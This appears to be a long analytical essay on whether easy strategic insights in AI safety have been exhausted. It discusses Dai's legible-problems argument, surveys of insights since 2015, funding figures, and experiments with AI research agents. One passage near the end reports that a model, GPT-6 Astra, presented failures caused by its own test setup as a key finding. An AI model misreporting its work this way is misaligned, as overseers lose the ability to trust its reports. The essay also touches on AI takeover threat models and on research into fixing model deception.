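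The clearest sign of a possible effect on policy is at Anthropic. In January 2026 the company published a new constitution for its Claude models, which sets out how it wants them to think and behave. Anthropic wrote that illegitimate seizures of power have historically needed many people's cooperation, and that it wants Claude to refuse to help, as a soldier or an official might, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Davidson and his co-authors had proposed this as one of their main measures nine months earlier. The resemblance doesn't prove that their proposal led to Anthropic's policy, since people at AI companies had worried about dictatorship for years.

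No government seems to have adopted a policy because of concern about gradual disempowerment. This is unsurprising, since "Gradual Disempowerment" says that nobody has a workable plan. Nobody seems to have published how much money either idea has attracted.

### Whether an early remark counts as a discovery

There is a good case for calling both papers elaborations of earlier ideas. People in or near the early circle had published the basic worries by 2004, and the later authors cite many of them. In 2013, Dai could describe the competitive scenario in a single sentence and expect Muehlhauser to understand it. On this reading, Muehlhauser was right about the easy insights, and also right that most of them had no clear write-up. It would also mean that exposition can take a long time, in this case from 2004 to 2025.

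On the other hand, an insight should change plans, and Dai's sentence apparently changed none. People who had made the remark but didn't know what followed from it had not discovered much. Dai gave even odds to a future in which AI progress was slow and spread over many projects, but MIRI kept spending most of its research money on the mathematics of a single safe AI. A funder who asked in 2013 what to do about gradual loss of influence would have received a few essays and some advice about investing.

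Precursors are also too easy to find in hindsight. The extropians and their successors wrote a great deal about the future over 30 years, and someone who already knows the answer can search all of it for a sentence that fits. Nobody counts the remarks that led nowhere or turned out to be wrong. Hanson's essay looks prophetic on wages, but in it he also assumed that brain uploads might well arrive before AI.

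Still, influence alone is a poor test of an insight, because a correct argument that everyone ignored would count as one only once it became popular. The early worries also affected plans. Bostrom argued in 2004 that, under certain conditions, only a coordinated global policy could keep competition from eliminating what people value, which gave early researchers another reason to want a single Friendly AI in charge. The coup argument is partly an objection to that solution, since a single power that can end all competition is also what a usurper would most want to control.

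A fairer test is whether someone who had read the early version would already have known what to do. A reader of Hanson and Bostrom would have known that competition could leave people behind and that the remedies were to own assets or coordinate globally, but not why a basic income might fail. A reader of Bostrom and Caplan would have feared a permanent dictatorship, but would have had no reason to check whether an AI model was loyal to the chief executive of the company that made it. By this test, each paper contains a modest new insight and many more old ones.

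Both insights could probably have been found in 2013, which is slight evidence against the claim that the easy ones had already been taken. The evidence would be stronger if the insights had surprised insiders. Shulman had spent years on related questions and advised on one of the papers, and he may well have thought of these points long before. As with the patient donor, no dated document has appeared that would settle whether he did.

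## A simple strategic argument published in 2025

In November 2025, twelve years after disputing Muehlhauser's claim, Dai published *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, a post of about 500 words on which safety problems people should work on. Dai wrote in the comments that it was "crazy" to find such a simple argument so late, assuming it was correct, important and new. If the argument was all three, the early researchers and everyone who came after them had missed at least one easy insight.

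Dai calls a safety problem "legible" if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and "illegible" if it is obscure, hard to follow or in a blind spot that many people share. Leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI while a problem they understand looks unsolved. Solving that problem removes a reason to wait, so they deploy the AI sooner. That leaves researchers less time to solve the illegible problems, which leaders don't delay deployment for. Work on legible problems may therefore do little good, or even harm, as work on making AI more capable can.

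Dai's examples of legible problems include an AI that helps terrorists build biological weapons and one that says it wants humans to go extinct. Dai suggests that the most legible problem for Elon Musk's company xAI is probably "wokeness". The post gives no examples of illegible problems because Dai expected most readers to dismiss any real example as not a problem.

Dai concluded that the most valuable work is explaining illegible problems to decision-makers. Trying to solve such problems directly is less valuable, because a company is unlikely to adopt a solution to a problem it doesn't see. Once leaders understand a problem, further work on it can become harmful if they still don't see other problems. Dai therefore wanted organisations to be ready to move on to other problems when their explanations succeed.

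### An invented timeline

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company will have a very capable AI ready in year 7. Its leaders understand problem A, which researchers will solve in year 10 at their present pace. They don't understand problem B, which a few other researchers will solve in year 12. The leaders will release the AI once it is ready and they know of no open problem. A donor can pay for one extra team, which could speed up work on A, speed up work on B, or convince the leaders that B is real.

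| What the extra team does | A solved | B solved | AI released | Open at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Year 10 | Year 12 | Year 10 | B, with 2 years of work left |
| Helps solve A | Year 6 | Year 12 | Year 7 | B, with 5 years of work left |
| Helps solve B | Year 10 | Year 9 | Year 10 | Neither, if the company uses the solution to B |
| Explains B to the leaders | Year 10 | Year 12 | Year 12 | Neither |

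Here the donor does harm by paying for work on A. The team succeeds completely, but the AI comes out three years earlier, so researchers lose three years they needed for B.

The result changes if B depends on A. Dai expected this objection from Christiano, who has defended RLHF partly as preparation for harder problems. If nobody can start the 12 years of work on B until A is solved, the extra team's help means B is solved in year 18 instead of year 22. The company still releases the AI with 11 years of work left on B, compared with 12 if the team had done nothing. Helping with A is no longer harmful, but it does little good unless somebody also tells the leaders about B. Dai responded by asking whether there were even less legible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on.

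### Whether leaders would wait

Many readers doubted that leaders would hold back an AI even if they understood a problem with it. One called the idea that they would "the halt assumption" and noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the "MechaHitler" incident involving xAI's chatbot, Grok. Another thought competition would lead companies to deploy a system even if somebody had clearly shown a 20% chance of catastrophe.

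If the leaders in the timeline release the AI in year 7 whatever happens, explaining B achieves nothing, and both problems are still unsolved at release unless the extra team helps with A. What to fund therefore depends on how leaders behave, and Dai's post contains no evidence about that.

Dai replied that the argument still works if "legible" problems are replaced with those that are likely to delay deployment. This makes it more accurate but less useful, because a funder must find out which problems those are. The revised argument may not cover the case that prompted the original, which was the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic to work on alignment. A commenter said that Anthropic was very unlikely to slow down over a poor model spec, the document that describes how its AI should behave. If so, Carlsmith could improve the document without bringing dangerous AI any closer.

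At least one senior figure has since treated open problems as a reason to slow down, as Dai assumed. The Rundown AI reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's Pachocki argued that companies could not safely keep scaling at full speed for long, because their methods for aligning and monitoring AI were not yet good enough. He wanted voluntary safety commitments to become mandatory. But he gave no threshold for a pause, and companies had so far kept scaling with these problems unsolved.

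Some evidence also suggests that visible progress makes people relax. Transformer describes a researcher, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. However, he doesn't decide when companies release AI, and he may be right that current methods are good enough.

Other objections would matter even if leaders did wait. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, worried less about false confidence than about work on legible problems making the hidden ones worse, and gave RLHF as the main example. He was also suspicious of any argument that people should avoid doing something good because others will react badly. Dai replied that the usual argument against making AI more capable has the same form, since a capable AI does harm only if somebody deploys it too early or fails to secure it.

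The commenter who raised Carlsmith's work also argued that the best time to work on a danger may be just before it becomes serious, when researchers can demonstrate it in experiments. By then it will probably be legible too. Dai compared problems that were equally easy to make progress on, but in practice the legible ones are often easier. A researcher who avoids them may end up with a problem nobody can make progress on.

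### Who had said it before

In the post, Dai suspected that someone might already have described the logic, perhaps in arguments about RLHF, and asked for citations. When the post had more than 200 points on LessWrong and nobody had supplied one, Dai wrote that this showed "just how terrible humans are at strategic thinking", relative to the challenge. Dai's reasoning was that people had discussed AI risk seriously for two to three decades without writing down something that should guide every choice of safety work. Some may have understood it intuitively, but Dai thought failing to put it into words was almost as bad as missing it. Dai then asked what other crucial considerations people were still missing.

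LessWrong's editors featured the post, and one of them called it a "simple and obvious argument that I have never heard before" in the notice. That editor had heard similar points in conversations about whether to take a particular job or work on a particular technique, but not the general argument.

Other readers thought people already knew the argument. One said a version was implicit in what they were doing, since MIRI had turned to persuading the public of arguments that specialists already accepted. Another had "essentially a 'duh' reaction", saw the argument as an application of replaceability, and found its core in a 2023 talk about choosing research. Replaceability is the idea that your work matters only to the extent that it changes what would have happened without you. If a company will solve a problem before release anyway, you add little by solving it first. This shows only that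 such work has low value, and concluding that it does harm also requires Dai's step about the release date.

The same reader quoted a private message from 2023 and drew a related point from it, that work on aligning ordinary AI systems helps bring about the future it prepares for. The message is another example of a strategic idea that stayed in private conversation until someone else published a similar one.

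Dai and Muehlhauser had the same dispute in 2013, when Muehlhauser thought insiders had already considered most of Dai's ideas and Dai asked why nobody had written them down. This time Dai also explained that an implicit understanding isn't enough, because nobody can use it to persuade people working on legible problems to switch, and even those who act on it may do so badly. Dai thought MIRI was concentrating too much on the danger of a takeover by misaligned AI. If somebody found a way to align AI, MIRI's case for holding back would collapse while many other problems were still hidden.

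The best precedent, Critch's *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), had been public for almost five years, but nobody in the discussion mentioned it. Critch gave each of ten research areas a score out of ten for how much it might help reduce the risk. Learning people's preferences and making AI reliable in unfamiliar conditions each got only one point. Companies already had a strong reason to pay for reliability research, because they need reliable systems before they can sell products. Critch also thought that progress on reliability would mostly help companies deploy AI sooner. When a reader questioned this, Critch replied that companies wait for a certain level of reliability before releasing a system, so better research moves the release date forward and leaves the released system about as reliable as it would have been.

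This is the central step in Dai's argument, although Critch applied it to one research area and did not conclude that people should fear such work for speeding things up. The reader's objection also applies to Dai's argument. Companies may weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed. If so, some of the progress would make systems safer, and only some would lead to earlier release.

Others had also come close to this argument. In the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, David Krueger described a "ditch of danger". Companies have no reason to deploy a badly aligned system, but a partly aligned one can be useful enough to sell while still being untrustworthy. In *Safety isn't safety without a social model* (2024), Critch argued that no technical field, including alignment, is certain to help humanity regardless of who uses its results.

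So Dai was wrong to think that nobody had written down the core of the argument. LessWrong's editors had also featured Critch's 2020 post, yet neither Dai nor the readers who called the idea familiar cited it. People in the field seem to have forgotten the idea rather than failed to find it. That doesn't make them look much better at strategy, but it calls for a different remedy, because paying for more new ideas would not help people remember existing ones.

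Critch had already advised researchers to prefer neglected areas, but Dai added the idea that explaining a hidden problem might be worth more than solving it. Critch's view was almost the opposite. He argued that researchers can make a demand on companies harder to dismiss by starting to publish solutions in advance, because companies can then no longer say the demand is impossible to meet. If he is right, solving a problem is sometimes the best way to get leaders to take it seriously.

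### What the argument cost

Dai woke up with the argument in mind. Dai had often said that more philosophers should work on AI safety, but Carlsmith's move had felt "inexplicably bad". Dai then realised that the real wish was for philosophers to work on problems that others couldn't see. Writing this up can't have taken long, so by these measures it was one of the insights in the field that took the least effort.

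The total effort behind the idea is harder to judge. Dai thinks the same considerations had unconsciously guided the choice of topics for some time. Someone without years of practice on neglected problems might not have woken up with the idea. The total also includes the effort Dai put into many posts that produced no new insight.

Readers disagreed about whether the delay was surprising. One argued that there are too many possible next steps for anyone to try them all. Another recalled Sandberg saying he once had all the pieces of Hanson's "grabby aliens" model, which concerns civilisations that expand through space, but failed to put them together.

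An early researcher could have found this argument, since it needed no experiment or discovery made after 2013. Dai made a similar point about Friendly AI research in 2013. In both cases, safety work does harm through its effect on other people. But hardly any company then had an AI that a safety problem might delay, so the 2025 argument would have been less useful and early researchers had less reason to look for it.

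### The list of hidden problems

Within days, after many requests for examples, Dai published *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, a list of 25 problems, most with links to earlier posts or comments. Several are philosophical, such as what makes something right or wrong and how to tell whether a philosophical argument is good. Others concern people, such as the possibility that human morality owes much to competition for status, or that the power AI gives someone will corrupt them.

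One item on strategy is relevant to planning a pause in AI development. If any one of many unsolved problems could cause a disaster, solving half of them in a short pause may help very little. A pause long enough to solve the rest could help much more per year. The list also includes "the problem of illegible problems" itself.

Dai felt some hopelessness about explaining all this to the people who matter. One hope was that future AI advisers would understand the problems, but they would have to be good at philosophy, and Dai thought few people saw the need for this. *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, also from November 2025, explains that it is hard to train AI in philosophy because nobody knows how to judge the answers. Its author knew of nobody working on this full-time and preferred a pause.

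Dai ended the list with a suggestion that came out of a discussion with the user WillPetillo. Convincing leaders that there are probably important problems they can't see may be more effective than explaining each problem separately. Leaders would then have a reason for caution even after solving every problem they knew about. However, the same warning would apply to almost any large decision, and it gives leaders no way to judge when they have waited long enough.

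### Whether anyone changed plans

One reader who had spent some time the month before on biological, chemical and nuclear threats involving AI reported now caring slightly less about protecting against them. On the EA Forum, six readers voted that they agreed with the post and none voted that they disagreed. The lack of opposition may mean only that people working on legible problems did not reply. The argument called their careers into question, and LessWrong's editor had hoped for more criticism from them.

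By May 2026, nearly 30 posts and comments had linked to the argument, including a yearly review of technical safety research and Dai's own list. So people were using the idea, at least in discussion. But no AI company or large funder seems to have announced a change of plans because of it. Carlsmith still joined Anthropic. When a reader suggested people could work there and explain hidden problems to their colleagues, Dai called it a good point and hoped Carlsmith would do more of this.

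## Attempts to list the major insights found since 2015

People tend to study the individual ideas that surprised them, which gives an uneven picture. Two people have looked more broadly. In August 2020 Max Daniel asked what major insights anyone had found since 2015, and in October 2025 a reviewer searched a new academic book for ideas that should change a funder's plans. Both found almost nothing, which seems to support the 2013 claim, though both looked at much more than AI and set a very high bar for what counted.

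### What Daniel asked for

Daniel posted his question on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who want to work out how to do the most good. He asked about macrostrategy and "global priorities research", which looks for high-level answers to that problem. He was interested in both from the viewpoint of longtermism, which EA Forum's *Essays on Longtermism Competition* defines as the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time.

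He counted an insight as novel only if somebody had found it for the first time, not if more people had come to accept an old idea. He illustrated "major" with three examples from before 2015: longtermism, the idea that people are more likely than nature to cause human extinction, and the idea that AI could change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did and that the change might not go well by default. He considered the "unilateralist's curse" a borderline case. This is the idea that if several people can each take a risky step alone, the one who most overrates its benefits will take it, even if all the others rightly hold back.

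Muehlhauser's 2013 claim was about easy strategic insights in general. An idea could change MIRI's or a funder's plans without being as important as the discovery that AI matters at all.

### The answers

Tobias Baumann, who studies how to reduce suffering in the far future, thought nobody had found anything since 2015 that was both new and major by Daniel's standard. He still thought the field had made significant progress, mostly through smaller insights and by refining and spreading old ideas. AI was one of his main examples. In 2015 most people in the field held what he called the "Bostrom-Yudkowsky view", but they had since come to disagree about how fast AI would take off, whether it would act as a single agent, and whether making it safe might be easy. Baumann called this shift major, but it was not a single insight, and critics had made many of the points before 2015.

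Later interviews partly confirm this shift. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts about their overall view of AI risk and found more opposition to the standard views than expected. Takeover by a misaligned AI was still the most common story. Seven experts accepted it to some degree, and two explicitly disagreed. Some worried more about the gradual disempowerment of humans. The last interview took place in February 2024, almost a year before the paper that made the phrase "gradual disempowerment" well known.

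Ajeya Cotra, who was then helping Open Philanthropy decide where to give money, thought the phrase "major insights" was loaded. In her view, early arguments had caused big swings in people's priorities because the questions were new and some insights were easy to find. She did not expect much of the later progress to cause such swings. She listed useful work since 2015 on when AI would arrive, how fast it would take off, dangers beyond the scenario in *Superintelligence*, and futures with many AI systems. None of it had given definitive answers, but it helped her choose between grants. She thought progress had probably been pretty good, given how little people had invested in it.

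Daniel gave his own answer in November. He agreed that no single insight met his standard, and instead named three broader developments: work on patient philanthropy, less emphasis on a short list of top causes, and more varied concerns about AI. He also went through suggestions people had made to him privately. The table lists the candidates from the thread that relate to AI. The verdicts are Daniel's unless attributed to someone else.

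| Candidate | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| More varied views of AI risk | Major but not new (Baumann) | Many of the criticisms predate 2015 |
| Inner misalignment | Refinement | Daniel said he understood it poorly and might be seriously wrong |
| Software copies of human brains could transform the economy | Major but old | Shulman traced the biggest ideas to Hanson's 1994 essay |
| Surrogate goals: giving an AI an extra goal so that threats target that goal | Probably old | Daniel was 70% sure that Yudkowsky would date it to before 2014 |
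| Failures to bargain and coordinate | Old | *Racing to the Precipice* had covered similar ground |
| Cooperation between agents that cannot communicate but can predict each other | Old; 40% likely to be new in a relevant way (Lukas Gloor) | People on LessWrong had discussed the basic ideas for years |
| The balance between attack and defence | New, then doubtful | Daniel could no longer see why he had called it new |
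| Building a field of AI policy | Important, but not a research finding | Daniel considered it obvious |
| Making AI safe in two steps | Possibly new | Daniel found this "kind of plausible" |
| Giving extra attention to risks that arrive unexpectedly early | Borderline major, possibly new (Cotton-Barratt) | Cotton-Barratt knew of no version before 2015 |

Daniel linked the two-step approach to the "Long Reflection", the idea that humanity should first make itself safe and then take a long time to decide what it wants. He called this the closest thing to a counterexample he had seen, though he wasn't sure it made sense or was desirable.

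Most of these verdicts are guesses about who had thought of something first. For instance, nobody in the thread reports asking Yudkowsky about surrogate goals. The verdicts have the same weakness as Muehlhauser's guesses in 2013, and they can be unstable, as Daniel's change of mind about attack and defence shows.

Daniel's decision to leave out AI policy shows a problem with the definition. He agreed that the idea had affected how the movement used its resources "quite dramatically", but excluded it because nobody seemed to have found it through research. He compared it to the strategic insights that business leaders sometimes have. But a consideration that changes plans is valuable to a funder wherever it comes from. If such ideas tend to come from people running organisations, a list of research findings will miss them.

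Cotton-Barratt's suggestion is probably the thread's best counterexample to the 2013 claim. It may be worth preparing for very capable AI to arrive in the next few years, even if it will probably take decades, because only people alive now can prepare for dangers that arrive sooner than expected, while later generations can prepare for those that arrive late. The argument doesn't depend on evidence from after 2013, and it can change what researchers work on. Another participant, who had recently reviewed ideas about the timing of such work, hadn't seen it in anything from before 2015 either. Cotton-Barratt warned that it was simple enough for several people to have found it independently, perhaps earlier.

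In his comment on brain emulation, Shulman described Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* as a polished account of ideas that people in the field already knew, and put Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in the same class. Muehlhauser had doubted that Bostrom's book held anything new to insiders. Shulman, an insider himself, largely agrees, though he doesn't name particular ideas or dates.

### The review of *Essays on Longtermism*

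In *Are longtermist ideas getting harder to find?*, posted on 18 October 2025, the forum user OscarD examines *Essays on Longtermism*, an academic collection published by Oxford University Press in 2025. OscarD takes the viewpoint of a junior adviser to the head of a large longtermist organisation. The adviser's job is to find new insights that could significantly change what the organisation does. OscarD read part of every essay and all of some, then sorted the essays into three groups.

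Of the 30 essays after the introduction, four restated ideas that their authors or others had already published. Twelve started from empirical or moral assumptions OscarD did not share. The other 14 were "academic curiosities", which shared OscarD's assumptions but had little bearing on practical decisions. No essay passed the test, though seven received an honourable mention.

The essay that came closest is about whether the present is an unusually influential time. If it isn't, longtermists should perhaps save much more of their money for later. Another that came close was a proposal for a chain of citizens' assemblies, each of which would judge how well the previous one had looked after the future and reward its members accordingly. OscarD liked the idea, but feared that each assembly would give generous rewards in the hope that the next would do the same. Only two essays were mainly about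 the danger of misaligned AI, and OscarD classed both as restatements.

OscarD listed ideas that would have met the bar, to show that it was not impossibly high. They include longtermism, existential risk from AI, the moral importance of digital minds, the risk of astronomical suffering, and the governance of space. The list also has several ideas developed mostly after 2015. These include Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" (that some future invention could by default destroy civilisation), the claim that this may be the most important century, and recent work on how to make a surviving civilisation much better.

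This is hard to reconcile with the answers from 2020. OscarD counts patient philanthropy as new and useful, whereas Daniel and Baumann thought the basic idea was old. *Why haven't we seen a promising longtermist intervention yet?* rejects it for a different reason, that foundations that give regularly are already looking for good opportunities and will probably still exist in the future. These sources disagree about whether the idea is new and whether anyone should act on it, so a count of such ideas depends heavily on who is counting.

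OscarD gave three possible explanations for finding so little in the book. The best seemed to be that such collections exist to make longtermism respectable in universities, not to announce discoveries. Slow academic publishing also seemed to explain much of it, since many of the best essays had already come out as forum posts or working papers. The third was that early thinkers, including those at FHI, had already found the easy ideas. OscarD considered one book only weak evidence for this, and said a proper test would compare many writings from different periods and places.

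A commenter, "cb", agreed that longtermist ideas were harder to find than in about 2017, but did not think the book was much evidence for it, because an argument that is important, plausible and new as well as fit for an academic press is much harder to write than one that only has to be fit for an academic press. The commenter also thought people slightly overrated the founding ideas compared with later arguments about the state of the world, which often make those ideas useful. OscarD replied that empirical findings would also count, and that new considerations might still be easier to find there.

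The method also has a flaw that neither of them mentions. OscarD set aside 12 essays because they rejected the usual assumptions, but a correct argument against one of those assumptions would be a crucial consideration. OscarD may have good reasons for rejecting all 12, but a search that excludes whatever conflicts with the funder's worldview can find ideas that adjust the funder's plans while missing many that would overturn them.

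### How much the lack of new insights proves

A field's founding ideas, such as the idea that AI might matter enormously, can be discovered only once, so even excellent later work will look minor beside them.

A simple calculation shows how much this can distort the comparison. Suppose that ideas arrived at a steady rate from 1998 and were as good after 2015 as before, and that Daniel's three examples were the best of the 17 years up to the end of 2014. There would then be about a 43% chance that nothing in the next five and a half years was as good as any of them. If the early period began with Good's 1959 prediction instead, the chance would be about 75%. On these assumptions, Daniel's result would not be surprising even if ideas had not become harder to find.

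But the number of new ideas probably depends on the amount of research as well as the number of years. If people did as much research between 2015 and 2020 as in the entire earlier period, the chance would be only about one in eight. If people could also recognise important ideas immediately, the lack of major insights would be fairly good evidence of a decline.

People usually can't identify major insights soon after they appear. Cotton-Barratt described how an idea might begin as a joke, then convince its inventor, then a few people in conversation, and only later appear in a blog post that many readers find unconvincing. Someone else may have to write a better version before most of the field accepts it. He thought this could take several years, and Daniel agreed. Daniel also cited research on nearly 25 million scientific papers, which found "sleeping beauties" in every field: papers that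 were ignored for decades, such as one from 1958 on artificial neural networks.

In 2020 the paper that made inner misalignment famous was only a year old. Nobody in the thread mentioned Christiano's 2016 argument that safety work should start from ordinary machine learning, which now looks like one of the most important strategic claims of the period. This may be partly because Daniel did not count details of how to make AI safe, although Christiano's argument was about which research to prioritise. The same people would probably give a different list in 2026.

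Only eighteen people posted in the thread, and several of them had worked on the ideas under discussion. People who work on macrostrategy professionally have a reason to see progress in it, and early researchers may overestimate how many of the ideas they had first. McLean's sample included nobody from MIRI, because nobody there was available for an interview. McLean also found that many ideas still existed only "in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations", so any list based on published work will be incomplete.

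Stefan Schubert suggested that major insights had become scarce because early researchers were so good that they quickly found most of them, so recent researchers need not be any worse. Muehlhauser had said nearly the same thing seven years earlier. Another participant, MichaelA, pointed out that people in this field probably had less training and experience than researchers elsewhere, which might explain slow progress even if plenty of ideas remained. He also asked what rate of progress Daniel was comparing the field with. Daniel said that he had other young fields in mind and that the shortfall was not large, but admitted that he had not thought much about what to expect.

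### People and money, then and now

In *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, Farquhar (2017) estimated what organisations spent on reducing extreme risks from AI. In 2014 nearly all the work took place at FHI and MIRI, and it cost $1.75 million. By 2016 more than 50 organisations had programmes, and spending had reached about $6.6 million.

The best figures for recent years are for grants. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the main funders, whose grants add up to roughly $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. Over half of the 2026 total comes from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), whose billion dollars covers other catastrophic risks as well as AI. Some of the money is counted twice because funders give to one another.

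| Year | People working full time on AI safety | Money |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2015 | Perhaps 30 | $1.75 million spent in 2014, of which $0.8 million on strategy |
| 2016 | No good count | $6.6 million spent, of which $1.5 million on strategy |
| 2022 | About 400, of whom 100 in non-technical work | No comparable total |
| 2025 | About 1,100, of whom 500 in non-technical work | About $570 million in grants |
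| 2026 | No comparable count | About $1.85 billion in expected grants |

The figure of 30 is one researcher's recollection of 2015. There seems to be no good count for 2020, when Daniel asked his question. The totals for 2022 and 2025 are rough estimates from staff pages and published work, and cover only organisations that present themselves as working on AI safety. They miss many academics and include some people who work on other subjects.

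Most of the new people are not looking for strategic insights, so a drop in insights per researcher would not show that productivity has collapsed. Strategy's share of spending had already fallen from 46% in 2014 to 23% in 2016, and the 500 people in non-technical work in 2025 included campaigners and government staff. Only about 170 of them worked at organisations that mainly do research. At one of these, with about 25 staff, an employee thought that perhaps a quarter of the work concerned very capable AI.

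Open-ended strategic research may not have grown much. Farquhar described FHI as the only large centre for AI strategy, and it closed in 2024. Forethought, which does similar work, had about eight people in 2025.

Money is an even worse measure than headcount. From the mid-2010s to 2025, funding grew about 300-fold, while the number of people grew perhaps 40-fold. The growth rates differ partly because the early figures cover spending and the later ones cover grants, but costs per person have also risen. Farquhar noted that a researcher who left a modestly funded non-profit for OpenAI might cost ten times as much without having ten times the effect.

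There is also no agreed number of insights to compare with the number of researchers. In the invented example with 20 easy ideas and 80 hard ones, a new idea took about six researcher-years once the easy ones had been found. At that rate, 170 researchers would find about 28 a year, and a quarter of them would find about seven. Nobody's list is nearly that long. This could mean that insights now take far more work than in the example, that few of these people are looking for them, or that the lists leave out most of the small ones. The headcounts are consistent with all three explanations.

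### Proposals for a different way of working

Daniel thought that early progress had come from individuals who each had a distinct, practical insight, and that most of the easy insights had already been found. He did not conclude that funders should give up on strategic research. He thought progress would now have to come from a system in which people specialise and build on one another's work, as scientists do. One person can summarise a scientific consensus afterwards, but it takes many scientists to produce it.

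As an example, Daniel compared ten people each giving a quick opinion on the same big question with ten people each spending the same time on a careful study of one part of it. He preferred the careful studies even if eight of the ten turned out to be useless, because others could build on the remaining two. Arguments about how fast AI will take off have used data from economic historians who reconstructed past growth rates, though the historians presumably did not expect this.

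Daniel made the same point about a paper by Leopold Aschenbrenner on economic growth and existential risk. Readers had asked how much it should change their overall view of whether faster growth is good. Daniel's own view hadn't changed much, but he thought the paper modelled one part of the question thoroughly, and he expected to learn a lot from 10 to 100 papers like it. He also wanted organisations to judge people more by their achievements than by how clever they seemed, and to teach missing skills such as applied statistics. He called these thoughts undeveloped, and some of them "unhelpfully flippant".

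Research on self-improving AI has since gone roughly the way Daniel hoped, with different people measuring different parts of the question, but it has improved old estimates more than it has produced new considerations. Specialisation seems to suit measurement better than the search for simple arguments that everyone has missed. Dai's 2025 argument about legible problems, for example, came from one person thinking about the whole field. However, Dai and the readers had forgotten that Critch made much of the argument in 2020. A central index of searchable work, which Daniel also proposed, might have helped them remember.

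Cotra pointed to an obstacle that comes before specialisation. She thought the world should invest much more in this work, but that large numbers of people could not join quickly because the questions were poorly scoped and nobody had broken them into manageable parts. Farquhar had similarly noticed in 2017 that funding for non-technical work lagged behind the rest of the field, probably because it was less clear how to train people for it. One reader of Farquhar's post asked for a strategic counterpart to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, with specific questions that a newcomer could start on. People who replied suggested *Superintelligence*, Yudkowsky's 2013 report and a list of studies that Muehlhauser had drawn up in 2014, but none of them knew of a document written for that purpose.

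Breaking a strategic question into smaller questions is itself strategic research, and often the hardest part of it, because the smaller questions depend on one another. More money can pay the people who can already do this, but it will not quickly produce more of them.

MichaelA suggested that full-time researchers could also work out which ideas are correct and matter enough to act on, since there may be a very large number of potentially important ones. Bloggers may be able to come up with ideas in their spare time, but checking them takes sustained effort and may be beyond most people. If he is right, strategic research would be worth funding mainly to test existing ideas, even if the researchers rarely found new ones.

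OscarD thought that spending less on longtermist philosophy was probably the right direction, but might be too hasty given such weak evidence. Funders could give philosophers narrower questions whose practical importance was already clear, but this might stifle the creativity that produces the rarest ideas. OscarD would keep funding some of this work even after decades without a new crucial consideration, because one more could matter so much.

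## Whether AI systems can find strategic insights cheaply

OpenAI announced in 2026 that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, the study of arrangements of points and shapes. Mathematicians can check every step of such a proof, and a computer can too if someone writes it in a formal language. People can therefore confirm the result without trusting the AI or knowing how it found the answer.

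Strategic arguments about AI risk cannot be checked this way. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) calls a question "conceptual" if people cannot realistically get the true answer and have no accepted method for settling it, but can still make progress by debating arguments. The paper gives whether humans have free will as an example and whether a mathematical conjecture is true as a counterexample. Most of what Dai and Muehlhauser disagreed about is conceptual in this sense.

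AI could make strategic insights easier to obtain by discovering new ideas, judging which ideas are good, or writing up what people already know. Researchers tested parts of this in 2026, but in the tests below they never asked an AI for a new strategic consideration and then asked insiders whether they had seen it before.

### Discovery

AI systems already find useful ideas cheaply where a benchmark can score them. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents ten common faults of language models to fix, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth). Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault. They read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about half an hour, saw its score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

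Twenty-eight safety researchers who had published on these faults spent up to eight hours each proposing methods. They proposed methods for seven of the ten faults, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the researchers' best, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, and a researcher cost $150 an hour. Five agents could therefore overtake the researchers for about $130 plus the cost of the chips, while eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200.

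Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest favoured the agents. The researchers had no chance to see how their ideas scored and revise them. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck.

Most of the agents' ideas were also familiar. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods followed a single published approach. When Chen and colleagues added an AI judge that rejected unoriginal proposals, the winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64, compared with 36 for the researchers' ideas. In open-ended tests, the more novel method did worse on sycophancy, but a similar change on power seeking led to much better results. The agents could produce unusual ideas on demand, but it took tests to find out which ones worked, and strategists have no such tests to run.

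Larger discoveries are harder for AI systems, even when they have a score to optimize. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each. Each model had to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that neither had seen. Fable 5 achieved none of the paper's improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved at most 15% of it, after an adjustment for slower training, and seems to have done so by copying older methods.

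Models seem better at suggesting a research direction than at working out how to pursue it. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had AI agents read the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025 and write more than 90,000 proposals, then compared these with the papers people published in those areas in 2026. The agents fell well short, mainly because they did not turn the directions into the concrete approaches that people went on to take.

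In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found much the same when they gave models tasks from Epoch's work and graded them as they would staff. The best two models met 65% of the requirements. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble designing workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text, so 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

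Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none of six newer models, including the two that led Epoch's index of AI ability, met Epoch's standard for employees.

Weakness at designing experiments may not matter much for strategic research, since Dai's argument about legible problems needed no experiment. Misjudging which findings matter, as GPT-6 Astra did, is a more serious weakness, because Dai's contribution was to notice that unease about one philosopher's job had implications for the whole field.

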